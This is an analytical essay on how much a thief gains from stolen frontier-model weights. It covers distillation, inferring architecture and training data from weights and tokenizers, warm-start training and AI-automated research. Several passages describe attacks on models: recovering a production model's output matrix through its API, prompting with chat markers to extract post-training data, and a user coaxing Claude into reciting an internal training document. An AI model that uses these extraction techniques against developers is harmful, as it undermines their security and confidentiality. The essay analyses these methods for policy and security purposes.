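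The timing also limits the claim about Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, less than seven weeks before Moonshot published K3's weights. Pretraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes longer than that, so Fable 5's answers could have contributed only to the final stages of K3's training. Most of the models that SecureWorld lists for DeepSeek came out after the original V3 and R1, so they could have helped only with later versions.

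The advisory also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure is the 2.8 million chip-hours of V3's final training run at $2 each, so it also leaves out salaries, failed experiments and every other kind of data. Buying the distilled data would have added little, since 150,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each cost about $22,500 at $15 per million tokens. The more important omission is the money American developers spent on making those answers good.

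The case that distillation has a large effect is much stronger in post-training, where a few hundred thousand good examples can transform a model. MiniMax and Alibaba allegedly collected tens of times that number, covering long programming tasks and tool use, where reinforcement learning is most expensive. Companies probably wouldn't keep up such elaborate operations for months if they gained nothing from them. It seems most likely that distillation has saved Chinese laboratories much time and money in post-training, especially for agents, and that they built most of the rest themselves.

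### What theft would add to distillation

For a model already on sale, a well-organised laboratory can therefore get much of the benefit of distillation without stealing anything. The weights would add the original reasoning, grades for every token and no risk of detection. Judging by the published results, post-training the student this way might cost about a tenth as much as reinforcement learning. The student would probably also be more reliable than one trained on answers alone. The thief could not expect it to become much more capable than the teacher, though whether stolen weights can help to produce a stronger model by other means is a separate question.

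A company that wants a small model for one task gains little from a tenfold saving, since the work costs thousands of dollars either way. The saving matters a great deal to a laboratory trying to match a developer that spent as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. But the laboratory would need enough chips to run the teacher, a student strong enough to learn from it, and a way to handle the difference between their tokenizers. Most laboratories that meet these conditions already have good post-training of their own.

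Stealing the weights helps a rival most when it can't distil the model through an API. Developers test their strongest models internally before selling them, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, so a rival can't use fake accounts to collect millions of answers from these models. In its June letter, Anthropic warned that distilling the models on sale would help China reach Mythos Preview's abilities sooner. A thief with Mythos Preview's weights would have had those abilities already and could have distilled the model directly.

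## What do the weights reveal about how the model was made?

Distillation copies what a model can do without showing how the developer achieved it. A laboratory that wants to build its own frontier models would rather have the recipe and could try to work it out from the stolen weights. The weights show most of the architecture but give only scattered clues about the training data and very few about the training process.

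### Reading the architecture

Google's open-weight Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model, is a convenient example. Its file contains 18 numbered groups of tensors with identical sizes, so the model has 18 layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism that work in parallel. A head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, and the match between one token's query and another's key sets how much of the value it passes on. These are the main tensors in each layer:

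| Tensor | Size | What a reader can infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query matrix | 1,024 × 640 | The model represents each token with 640 numbers (its width) |
| Query scaling | 256 | Each head uses 256 numbers, so there are 1,024 / 256 = 4 query heads |
| Key and value matrices | 256 × 640 each | All four query heads share one set of keys and values, which keeps the attention cache small |
| Attention output matrix | 640 × 1,024 | The heads' results return to the model's normal width |
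| Gate and up matrices | 2,048 × 640 each | The large block has an inner width of 2,048 and a gated design |
| Down matrix | 640 × 2,048 | The block's result returns to the normal width |

The reader can check this by counting the weights. The matrices and a few small scaling tensors add up to 5,573,632 weights per layer, or 100,325,376 in 18 layers. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) gives the same total for the model without its token table and final scaling step.

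In a mixture-of-experts model, the router's matrix has one row for each expert. A thief with Kimi K3's file could count 896 experts, but the tensor sizes would not show that the router picks 16 of them for each token. Other settings also have no weights of their own. One is the activation function, a simple formula the model applies between two matrices. Another is how far a layer can attend, which in most of Gemma's layers is only to nearby tokens.

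Such settings are often in a small configuration file or in the code. A thief who has neither can try likely values and see which ones make the model predict ordinary text best. According to one answer in *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, testing the standard activation functions would not take long, but language models are strangely resilient, so a wrong choice might still work and could leave the thief with a slightly damaged model. Another answer estimates that the whole job would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how much of the architecture is new. It notes that getting Gemma to work properly took considerable effort, even with a paper and a faulty program to start from.

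The upper end of that range seems far too high for a model built mainly from published parts, and at least one OpenAI model was built that way. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in 2025, Raschka wrote in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* that at first glance their architecture contained nothing novel or unusual. OpenAI may have kept its newest designs out of models it was giving away.

A thief with the weights file could read off a model's basic dimensions in seconds, which developers of closed models often keep secret. Outsiders can sometimes find these without the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found the widths of two OpenAI models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), using only the API. A model's last step multiplies a list of numbers, as long as the model's width, by a large matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary.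 The scores for different prompts can therefore vary in only as many independent directions as the model is wide, and an outsider can count those directions with enough prompts. For less than $20, the team also recovered the matrix itself, which is part of the weights, for both models, up to some mathematical ambiguity. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000.

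### What tokens reveal about the data

A thief needs the model's tokenizer to run it, and the tokenizer contains some information about the text its developer built it from. Most developers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, finds the most common pair of neighbours in a large sample of text, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore depends on the sample. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, which suggests the sample contained a lot of computer code.

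Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used the whole list of merges to estimate the mixture. Suppose that category i makes up a share α_i of the sample, and that pair p occurs c_i(p) times in a standard amount of text from that category, after all the earlier merges. If the algorithm merged pair m next, then

Σ α_i c_i(m) ≥ Σ α_i c_i(p) for every other pair p

Each merge gives a new set of inequalities, and the method finds the shares that violate them least. On tokenizers built from known mixtures of five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 20 for random guessing. For mixtures of web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code, which have more vocabulary in common, it was about 1.3 points.

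The team estimated that code made up 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer, and that 39% of the text used for GPT-4o's was not in English. But a developer may train the tokenizer on different text than the model. For Meta's first LLaMA, the method estimated that books made up 23% of the tokenizer's text, while Meta reported 4.5% for the model's training data. Llama 3's tokenizer copies its first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's, so those merges reveal nothing about Meta's data. Developers of closed models often publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate costs, and a thief learns nothing extra by stealing a published tokenizer.

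Weights can show which tokens appeared in a model's training data. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a September 2025 analysis, examined the table in which gpt-oss stores a row of numbers for each token. About 936 rows had unusually small values. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so these tokens probably never appeared in the training text to push their values back up.

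Some of the non-English tokens with the largest values were names or phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites. The analyst asked GPT-5 and gpt-oss models to translate 50 unusual Chinese tokens, four times each. The models often translated some of them correctly, which suggests that those strings were in the training data. The recognised tokens tended to get more search results on GitHub, a code-sharing site (correlation 0.45), so GitHub is a possible but unproven source.

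This analysis revealed less about the data than the model card that OpenAI published with the weights did. According to the card, the data consisted of trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, technology, programming and general knowledge. OpenAI used filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful material, especially about hazardous biology.

### Comparing two versions of a model

A thief who has both the base model and the post-trained model can subtract one from the other to see what post-training changed. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this difference to search many public documents for suitable training data. They calculated how training on each document would shift the base model's weights, then chose documents whose combined shift pointed in the same direction as the actual change from post-training.

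In the main test, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 models with 355 million parameters to classify texts, using 10,000 examples for each task. The method then picked 1,000 out of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, which the fine-tuned model labelled. New models trained on different data reached these accuracies:

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Real data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News stories, 4 topics | 66% | 80% | 88% |
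| Encyclopedia entries, 14 types | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Film reviews, good or bad | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The selected passages were useful substitutes for the original data, but the method did not recover the data itself. In the news test, the passages were hardly closer to the real stories than random ones (a distance of 1.07 compared with 1.11). The method did better when the team hid some of the real data among the public documents. That could help a thief, since developers take much of their data from the public web.

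Applying the method to a frontier model would be far harder. Each of the 10,000 examples had at most 64 tokens, so the whole training set was smaller than a single long prompt for K3. The team also knew how the developer had trained the model, including the optimiser. And the method can't recover pretraining data in this way unless the thief has the random numbers from which pretraining began. Snapshots saved during training would help a thief. Morris and colleagues had none, so they made artificial ones by blending the two models.

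Other researchers have used the difference between two models' weights to find which kinds of behaviour post-training changed. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) calculated the main directions of change in each layer of three open models, then ran a million conversations through the models to see which conversations matched each direction. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had far more directions related to emoji than the other two, and it also used emoji more often in a separate test. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

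The training data for one of the three, OLMo, are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check their results. In a sample of OLMo's post-training data, the method found Midjourney prompts, which made up only about 0.1%, but found no direction for political content, which made up 2% to 4%. The researchers suggest that some data don't change a model's behaviour much. If so, a thief could learn which behaviours the developer had changed, but not how much data of each kind it had used.

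These comparisons work best when the training had one narrow purpose. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal values of 33 models before and after fine-tuning for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking cakes. The comparison used only the first five tokens of unrelated web text. An AI agent given these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. However, mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the signal, and the researchers doubt that their narrow examples resemble the broad training of a chat model. A frontier developer's post-training covers many tasks, so this method would probably reveal little about it.

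### Getting the model to recite its training

A more direct approach is to get the model to repeat its training data. In post-training, developers introduce special markers that show where each message in a conversation begins. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, gave models only the marker that opens a user's message and let them continue. The models often made up a user's question and then answered it, and many of the results closely resembled their post-training data.

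The team generated a million such texts with OLMo 2 and compared them with the model's real post-training data. One was a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the same problem and solution as the original but different wrong answers. Comparing exact wording missed most such cases, and comparing meanings found at least ten times as many matches. The model was more likely to reproduce an example if the data contained several versions of it or if something similar had appeared earlier in training.

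Barbero and colleagues then fine-tuned a base model on about 930,000 extracted examples. It did slightly better than a model trained on the original data on school mathematics problems (78% vs 74%), but worse on harder mathematics (17% vs 21%) and much worse at following instructions (50% vs 66%).

The method also recovered questions used for reinforcement learning, some word for word. This is surprising because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly train a model to predict the questions. In another experiment, the team extracted 57,000 mathematics problems from a model trained with reinforcement learning and used them to train a fresh copy of its base model. The new model did about as well on four mathematics tests as the model the problems came from.

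These results are the most useful for a thief who wants the developer's post-training data. An API normally adds the markers itself, so its customers can't easily use this method. But similar test scores don't prove that the thief has recovered the original data, because any large collection of a good model's answers can be valuable for training, as distillation shows. The team also used Google's Gemini 2.5 to discard faulty examples.

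A model can sometimes recite internal documents too. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* describes how Richard Weiss, a user without access to the weights, got Claude 4.5 Opus to reproduce a long text about its intended character and values. After noticing that the model kept producing fragments of the text, Weiss used several copies of the model to reconstruct the rest. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training, and called Weiss's version "pretty faithful" to the original. According to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic published the full text, which is more than 35,000 tokens long, in January 2026. A thief with the weights could extract such a document more reliably, because the model would usually give very high probabilities to the words of a memorised passage.

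The method works only for documents that the developer trained the model on. Banerjee suggests that if OpenAI trained a model on its internal documents, a thief could extract trade secrets by prompting it. A commenter on the post doubts that current models' training data include the methods used to make them. Training doesn't give a model a memory of how it was trained, so without such documents its answers can only be guesses based on text about other models. The best target would be a version for internal use that a company had trained on its own code and research notes.

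A thief could also ask another AI model to examine the weights. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave GPT-6 Astra the middle layers of three small language models. One had trained on English, one on Python code and one on Japanese in Roman letters, and Astra named the right language in all six attempts. Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 and newly trained models of the same kinds. In all 15 attempts, Claude found the attention heads that copy earlier text, but answered "English" when asked about the training data. Kundu concludes that Claude could read structures it recognised but was guessing about the training data. The test models had 7 million parameters, and frontier models are hundreds of thousands of times larger.

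### What leaves little or no trace

Much of the recipe affects the final weights without being recoverable from them.

| Part of the recipe | What a thief might find | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning-rate schedule | A rough total for the whole run | When the rate rose and fell |
| Data filters | Subjects the model knows little about | The filtering rules, and whether the developer ever had the missing text |
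| Reinforcement learning environments | Some of the questions | The virtual machines, tools and automatic checks |
| Failed experiments | Nothing | What the developer tried and why it failed |
| Training software | At most some number formats | How thousands of chips shared the work and recovered from faults |

The learning rate is a good example of how this information gets lost. If a token never appears in training, weight decay is the only thing that changes its row in a table like the one in gpt-oss. With learning rate η_t at step t and decay strength λ, each step multiplies the row by 1 − λη_t. Over the whole run, the row shrinks by a factor of about

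exp(−λ Σ η_t)

A thief who knew λ and the row's original size could calculate the sum of all the learning rates. But different schedules can have the same sum, including a short run at a high rate, a long run at a low rate, and many runs in which the rate rises and falls.

Some of the choices missing from the weights matter a great deal. For example, a thief would have no obvious way to tell from the finished weights that the developer had calculated the last layer at higher numerical precision during reinforcement learning. That change raised the performance ceiling in experiments by Khatri and colleagues. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also mention subtle training tricks that leave no obvious signature, but they are describing what people outside a company can observe without the weights.

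Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind a model, and they count architectural designs among those innovations. Their remark is therefore compatible with Banerjee's view that weights reveal the architecture and not much else. Some of those designs are valuable. For example, an expert could probably work out the mixture of attention layers that keeps K3's cache small by examining its tensors.

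Banerjee's summary is a little too strong, because a thief can also recover some of the questions used in post-training and find substitutes for some of the data. It is more accurate for a laboratory that hopes to repeat the whole process. DeepSeek published the weights of both R1 and its base model, so anyone could compare them. Months later, Morris and colleagues noted that people were still speculating about the data DeepSeek had used to turn the base model into R1.

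## Can a thief train a stronger model starting from the stolen weights?

A thief who can't work out the recipe from the stolen weights can still train them further. Engineers call this a warm start because the new run begins from an existing model instead of random numbers. If this worked perfectly, the thief would get the full benefit of the developer's training and pay only for the improvement.

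### Continuing the pretraining

The simplest way to build on the stolen weights is continued pretraining, in which the thief keeps training the model on new text the same way the developer did. But a thief with only the finished weights can't resume the developer's run exactly where it stopped.

The thief lacks the optimiser's state, the two running averages that Adam keeps for every weight, and has to start both from zero. This is a minor problem because the averages mostly reflect recent training steps. With a common setting, a step's contribution to even the slower average halves in about 14 steps, so the thief can soon rebuild both.

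The learning rate causes more trouble. Developers usually raise it quickly at the start, hold it constant for most of the run, then lower it almost to zero in a last phase called annealing. In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which studied a less common type of language model, annealing improved the loss (the prediction error) by about 2.45%. Annealing makes a model better to use but harder to train further. At the low final rate the model learns new material slowly, and if the thief raises the rate again, the larger adjustments disrupt what it has already learned. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from before annealing consistently reached a lower loss on the new data than annealed ones. A developer may have stored such checkpoints, but its customers normally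 use the annealed model.

The thief also lacks the original data. A model trained only on new text gradually loses earlier skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy, called replay, is to mix in some of the original data.

Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, tested these remedies on models that had already trained on one large collection of English text. They continued training with hundreds of billions of tokens from another English collection or from German text. They raised the learning rate, lowered it again, and replayed old data, which made up 5% of the mixture for English and 25% for German. On average, the models did about as well as models trained from scratch on both collections, using much less compute. The team tested the largest model, with 10 billion parameters,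 only on the switch between English collections. Raising the peak learning rate helped the models learn the new material but made them forget more of the old.

The team had the original data to replay. A thief would have to use similar public text, which is probably good enough to replace web pages and code but not material the developer bought or produced. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe how DeepSeek continued training its V2 model on 6 trillion tokens, mostly to improve its programming. DeepSeek started from a checkpoint it had not yet annealed and replayed 30% old data. It had both the checkpoint and the data because the model was its own.

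Choosing the training settings still takes trial and error. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) notes that engineers rely heavily on rules of thumb for the learning rate and batch size. It proposes a measure of how much training a checkpoint has effectively had, which engineers could use to predict good settings.

### Products built on other companies' weights

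Several companies have built competitive products from weights that someone else trained. The best known is Cursor, which built its programming model, Composer 2, from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor compared possible starting models on programming knowledge, efficiency, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It did most of the continued pretraining on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then ran a shorter phase on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens and a little fine-tuning on coding tasks.

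Cursor also used a smaller Qwen model to test whether continued pretraining was worthwhile. It gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after continued pretraining also scored higher after reinforcement learning.

Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2 came from Moonshot's Kimi base, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes it as a quarter of the pretraining. Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint, according to handyai's *Model Drop* (2026), and Cursor's share rose to 85%. Composer 2.5 ranked third on an index of coding agents run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis,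 according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. If these shares are right, starting from Moonshot's weights saved Cursor about a quarter of the compute for the first model and 15% for the second.

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases and news, spent far less compute. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how the company built a model for legal, tax and news work from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B. They started from the post-trained version and updated all its weights, through continued pretraining, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The team had at most three dozen engineers and scientists and 368 Nvidia B200 chips. The final run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40 million, mostly for research, infrastructure and experiments that the company can reuse. These are some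 of the scores before and after:

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal work as an agent | 70.6 | 85.7 |
| Long texts | 53.0 | 75.3 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 94.0 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |
| Average of all tests | 73.0 | 78.5 |

Chen and colleagues say that their training made up for as much as seven months of progress by the leading companies. That estimate is generous, because the company chose the tests, nearly half of them concern law, and the political neutrality test alone accounts for about a third of the rise in the average score. Thomson also became slightly worse at coding. Still, a small team without Alibaba's training data made a strong model clearly better in the team's own field without losing much elsewhere. A thief with a similar team could probably do the same with a stolen model.

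### Copying layers and experts

A thief with plenty of compute may want a larger model than the stolen one. The usual way to add the extra weights is to copy existing ones.

Engineers can make a model deeper by copying its layers. If the model has layers 1, 2 and 3, they can stack the copies on top (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3) or put each copy next to its original (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3). Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Sunk Costs* that the second arrangement works better for well-trained models. In such models the weights mostly get larger from one layer to the next. Stacking puts the small weights of the first layer straight after the large ones of the last, and some of the training then goes into repairing the jump.

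In a mixture-of-experts model, engineers can also copy the experts and route each token to twice as many. Exact copies would receive the same corrections during training and stay identical, so Wang and colleagues added a little random noise to help the copies specialise.

They tested both methods on a 17-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 600 billion tokens. They doubled its layers and trained it on 300 billion more tokens, then doubled its experts and trained it on another 100 billion. The resulting 70-billion-parameter model averaged 64.2% on a set of tests, compared with 58.6% for the original. A model trained from scratch with only the compute used for this extra training averaged 58.0%.

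That comparison leaves out the compute used to train the original model, which a thief doesn't have to supply. When the team included it in experiments with smaller models, growing a model worked about as well as training one from scratch. So growth at best preserved the value of the original compute, and only if the extra compute was of at least the same order of magnitude.

"Upcycling" turns a conventional, or dense, model into a mixture of experts. In the basic version, engineers copy each layer's large block several times, call the copies experts, and add a router with random weights. The new model is initially as good as the old one, because every expert gives the same result. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on widely used training software, describes a version with smaller experts. The software cuts a block in half, copies both halves,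 and sets up the router so that it always picks one copy of each half. *Marco-MoE* (2026), which covers a family of multilingual models, describes resetting some of each expert's weights to random values to help identical experts specialise.

A thief might have little use for upcycling, since Kimi K3 and many other leading models are already mixtures of experts. But researchers have measured in unusual detail when upcycling stops being worthwhile.

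### When a fresh start catches up

*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) gave early evidence that starting from trained weights can produce a worse model. Small networks trained on half of a dataset and then on all of it did worse on new examples than networks trained on the whole dataset from random weights. This is counterintuitive, because the weights from the first half should already be close to a good solution.

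Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found a related effect in language models. If the dense model trained on D₁ tokens and the upcycled model on another D₂, the final loss for a given size of model is

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

A, E and the three α values are positive constants. The number of earlier tokens, D₁, appears twice. Increasing it lowers the loss at the start, but also makes the exponent of D₂ smaller, so each new token helps less. With the team's fitted values and 100 billion earlier tokens, doubling D₂ removes about 4% of the part of the upcycled model's loss that depends on data. A mixture of experts trained from scratch starts with a higher loss, but each doubling removes about 11%.

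Training from scratch can catch up with upcycling early. When a dense model with a billion parameters was upcycled into one with eight experts, 4 billion tokens of dense training plus 4 billion after upcycling only matched 4 billion tokens of training from scratch. With larger models, training from scratch caught up even sooner. Liew and colleagues use this to explain why earlier studies disagreed. One found that upcycling a model trained on 2 trillion tokens and continuing for 0.4 trillion was as good as training from scratch on 2.4 trillion, so starting from the old model saved all 2 trillion tokens. Another found that a model trained from scratch caught up after fewer tokens than the dense model had originally been trained on.

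Liew and Kato (*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, 2025) fitted the same kind of formula to more than 450 training runs, covering continued pretraining and model growth. The slowdown was worse for growth than for continued pretraining. A model enlarged from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters was ahead at first, but a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch eventually overtook it. The formula also fitted runs with replay and runs that began before annealing, so these usual remedies don't remove the effect. It predicts that a lightly trained starting model would eventually beat a heavily trained one, but they could not confirm this even in very long runs. A thief therefore has no clear reason to prefer a less thoroughly trained model.

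Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, looked at how far one can enlarge a model. They assumed they had only its weights, as a thief would. Their method, which borrows from Ash and Adams, places each old matrix W in the corner of a larger one, shrinks it and adds noise:

W_new = 0.4 × (W padded with zeros) + noise

This spoils the model's answers at first, but they recover within a few steps of training. In the end the method beat a more careful one designed to keep the enlarged model's answers unchanged. Doubling the number of parameters gave the most reliable gains. Beyond some limit, training from scratch was at least as good. The advantage was greatest below 20 training tokens per parameter and shrank with longer training, but developers often train for much longer than that.

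Nearly all this evidence comes from models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Even the 70-billion-parameter model is 40 times smaller than Kimi K3, so the exact crossover for a frontier model is unknown.

### The most a stolen file can save

Reusing stolen weights can save at most the compute that went into training them. If the compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, a year-old model took a fifth of the compute of a new run, so even perfect reuse saves a leading laboratory only 20%. In general, if compute grows by a factor of g each year and the model is t years old, the limit is 1/gᵗ of the new run's compute.

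The file is worth much more to a thief with less compute. In this table, a frontier run today counts as 100 units and the thief can afford 10:

| Age of stolen model | Compute in the file | Most a frontier laboratory could save | Thief's total with perfect reuse | Compared with the thief's 10 units alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New | 100 | 100% | 110 | 11 times |
| 6 months | 45 | 45% | 55 | 5.5 times |
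| 1 year | 20 | 20% | 30 | 3 times |
| 2 years | 4 | 4% | 14 | 1.4 times |

Frontier runs reached 10 units about 17 months ago, so a thief who trains from scratch is 17 months behind. Starting from a stolen year-old model brings the total to 30 units, which is nine months behind. The stolen model was already 12 months behind, so the thief's own training adds three months of progress. With a brand-new model, it adds about three weeks. A thief with little compute therefore gains a great deal from the stolen weights but can't improve on them much, at least not across all of the model's abilities.

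These figures are optimistic. Training methods also improve, and if they halve the compute needed each year, a year-old model is worth only a tenth of a new run instead of a fifth. The thief with 10 units and a brand-new model has far less than the extra compute that Wang and colleagues recommend for enlarging a model. That thief would do better to keep the model at its original size and specialise it, as Thomson Reuters did.

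The table also leaves out the time and research that went into the stolen model. A company that has never trained a large model would save much more than compute, because it would skip the failed runs before its first good one.

### Why developers still start afresh

Developers have the optimiser's state, the original data and checkpoints from before annealing, all of which a thief lacks. Yet Mallik and colleagues observed in May 2026 that enlarging old models was still rare in production, despite years of research. They blame the work of adapting the methods to each new architecture, uncertainty about how far a model can grow, and the difficulty of choosing the training settings. Enlarging a year-old model would save at most a fifth of the compute, so a developer has little reason to take those risks on its most expensive run.

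New generations also tend to change the architecture. Moonshot AI built Kimi K3 around a new attention mechanism, Kimi Delta Attention, and a new component called Attention Residuals. K3 has 2.7 times as many parameters as K2.5, more than the doubling that worked most reliably for Mallik and colleagues. A model trained from old weights can also keep habits and knowledge that its developer would now prefer to filter out of the training data.

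OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how they start their training runs, so outsiders can't be sure that they always start from scratch. Chen and colleagues expect reusing existing weights to become more attractive, because they see a general consensus that more large-scale pretraining no longer brings large improvements. The gains in DeepSeek's V4 base models suggest that it still does.

Developers routinely reuse weights within a model generation. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro, released three months after K3, as a post-trained version of K3. K3 had trailed GPT 5.6 Sol in Moonshot's own tests, but K3.1 Pro overtook the newer GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index. A thief with equally good post-training could improve a stolen model in the same way.

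Companies that depend on another developer's weights also need a source of newer ones. In November 2026 Cursor, by then owned by SpaceX, told two US House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). Cursor can switch to another supplier or work with SpaceX on Grok models. A thief whose stolen model is outdated must steal again, find a good open-weight model, or pay for a full training run.

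## How much can a stolen model help by doing AI research?

A thief who has to pay for a full training run can still use the stolen model to help with it. The model can write training software, run experiments and prepare data, much as a hired engineer would. The new model contains none of the stolen weights, so the limits on reusing old weights don't apply, and it can be larger and have a different architecture. The value of this labour depends on how much of a laboratory's work the stolen model can do, and on what slows down the rest.

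### Work a model can do on its successor

Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) sorts the output of the company's agents into these phases. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August the agents were also doing much more troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding office hours.

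A model can also produce training data for its successor. If a laboratory can check the model's answers, it can train the successor on only the correct ones, whereas in ordinary distillation the student also copies the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the stolen model solves a certain kind of programming problem in 10% of its attempts. If it tries each problem 32 times, it will solve about 97% of them at least once. Automatic tests can pick out the successes, so the successor can train on correct solutions to problems that the stolen model usually gets wrong.

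Where no automatic test exists, the stolen model can grade the successor's answers against written criteria. Grading mistakes matter most on hard problems. Suppose the grader accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. If the successor is right half the time, 1,000 attempts produce 500 correct answers and 25 wrong ones that pass. If it is right only 2% of the time, 20 correct answers and 49 wrong ones pass, so most of the answers that training rewards are wrong.

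The stolen model can also build task environments for reinforcement learning, much as Cursor's agents made practice tasks. The new environments could replace the developer's, which the weights don't contain, but someone would still have to check the new ones for loopholes.

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, warns that China could use stolen internal models to automate research and supply training data. Developers already use their own models in these ways. At Google DeepMind, AI systems help researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*).

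### What the developers measured in 2026

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November it published newer figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main ones. The August figure below comes from the September report.

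| Measure at OpenAI | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks of 2 to 4 human hours that agents completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 human hours that agents completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's use of agents per day, at list prices | over $600 (August) | $2,400 |

The heaviest users ran up as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

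The 46% success rate covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it doesn't measure the share of research that agents did. The mix of those tasks also changed during the year, so some of the improvement may come from better choices about what to delegate. In the September report, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so a thief would need people who can give the same kind of help.

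Success also varied with the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. The lower rate is a problem for a thief, who may need such software before they can use the stolen model.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. If output is proportional to team size, the median answer implies that 60 researchers with agents achieve about as much as 100 without, so agents raise each person's output by about two-thirds. This is only an opinion about a hypothetical trade, but it is a direct estimate of what the agents' labour is worth.

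The most detailed outside assessment comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate from benchmark scores as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

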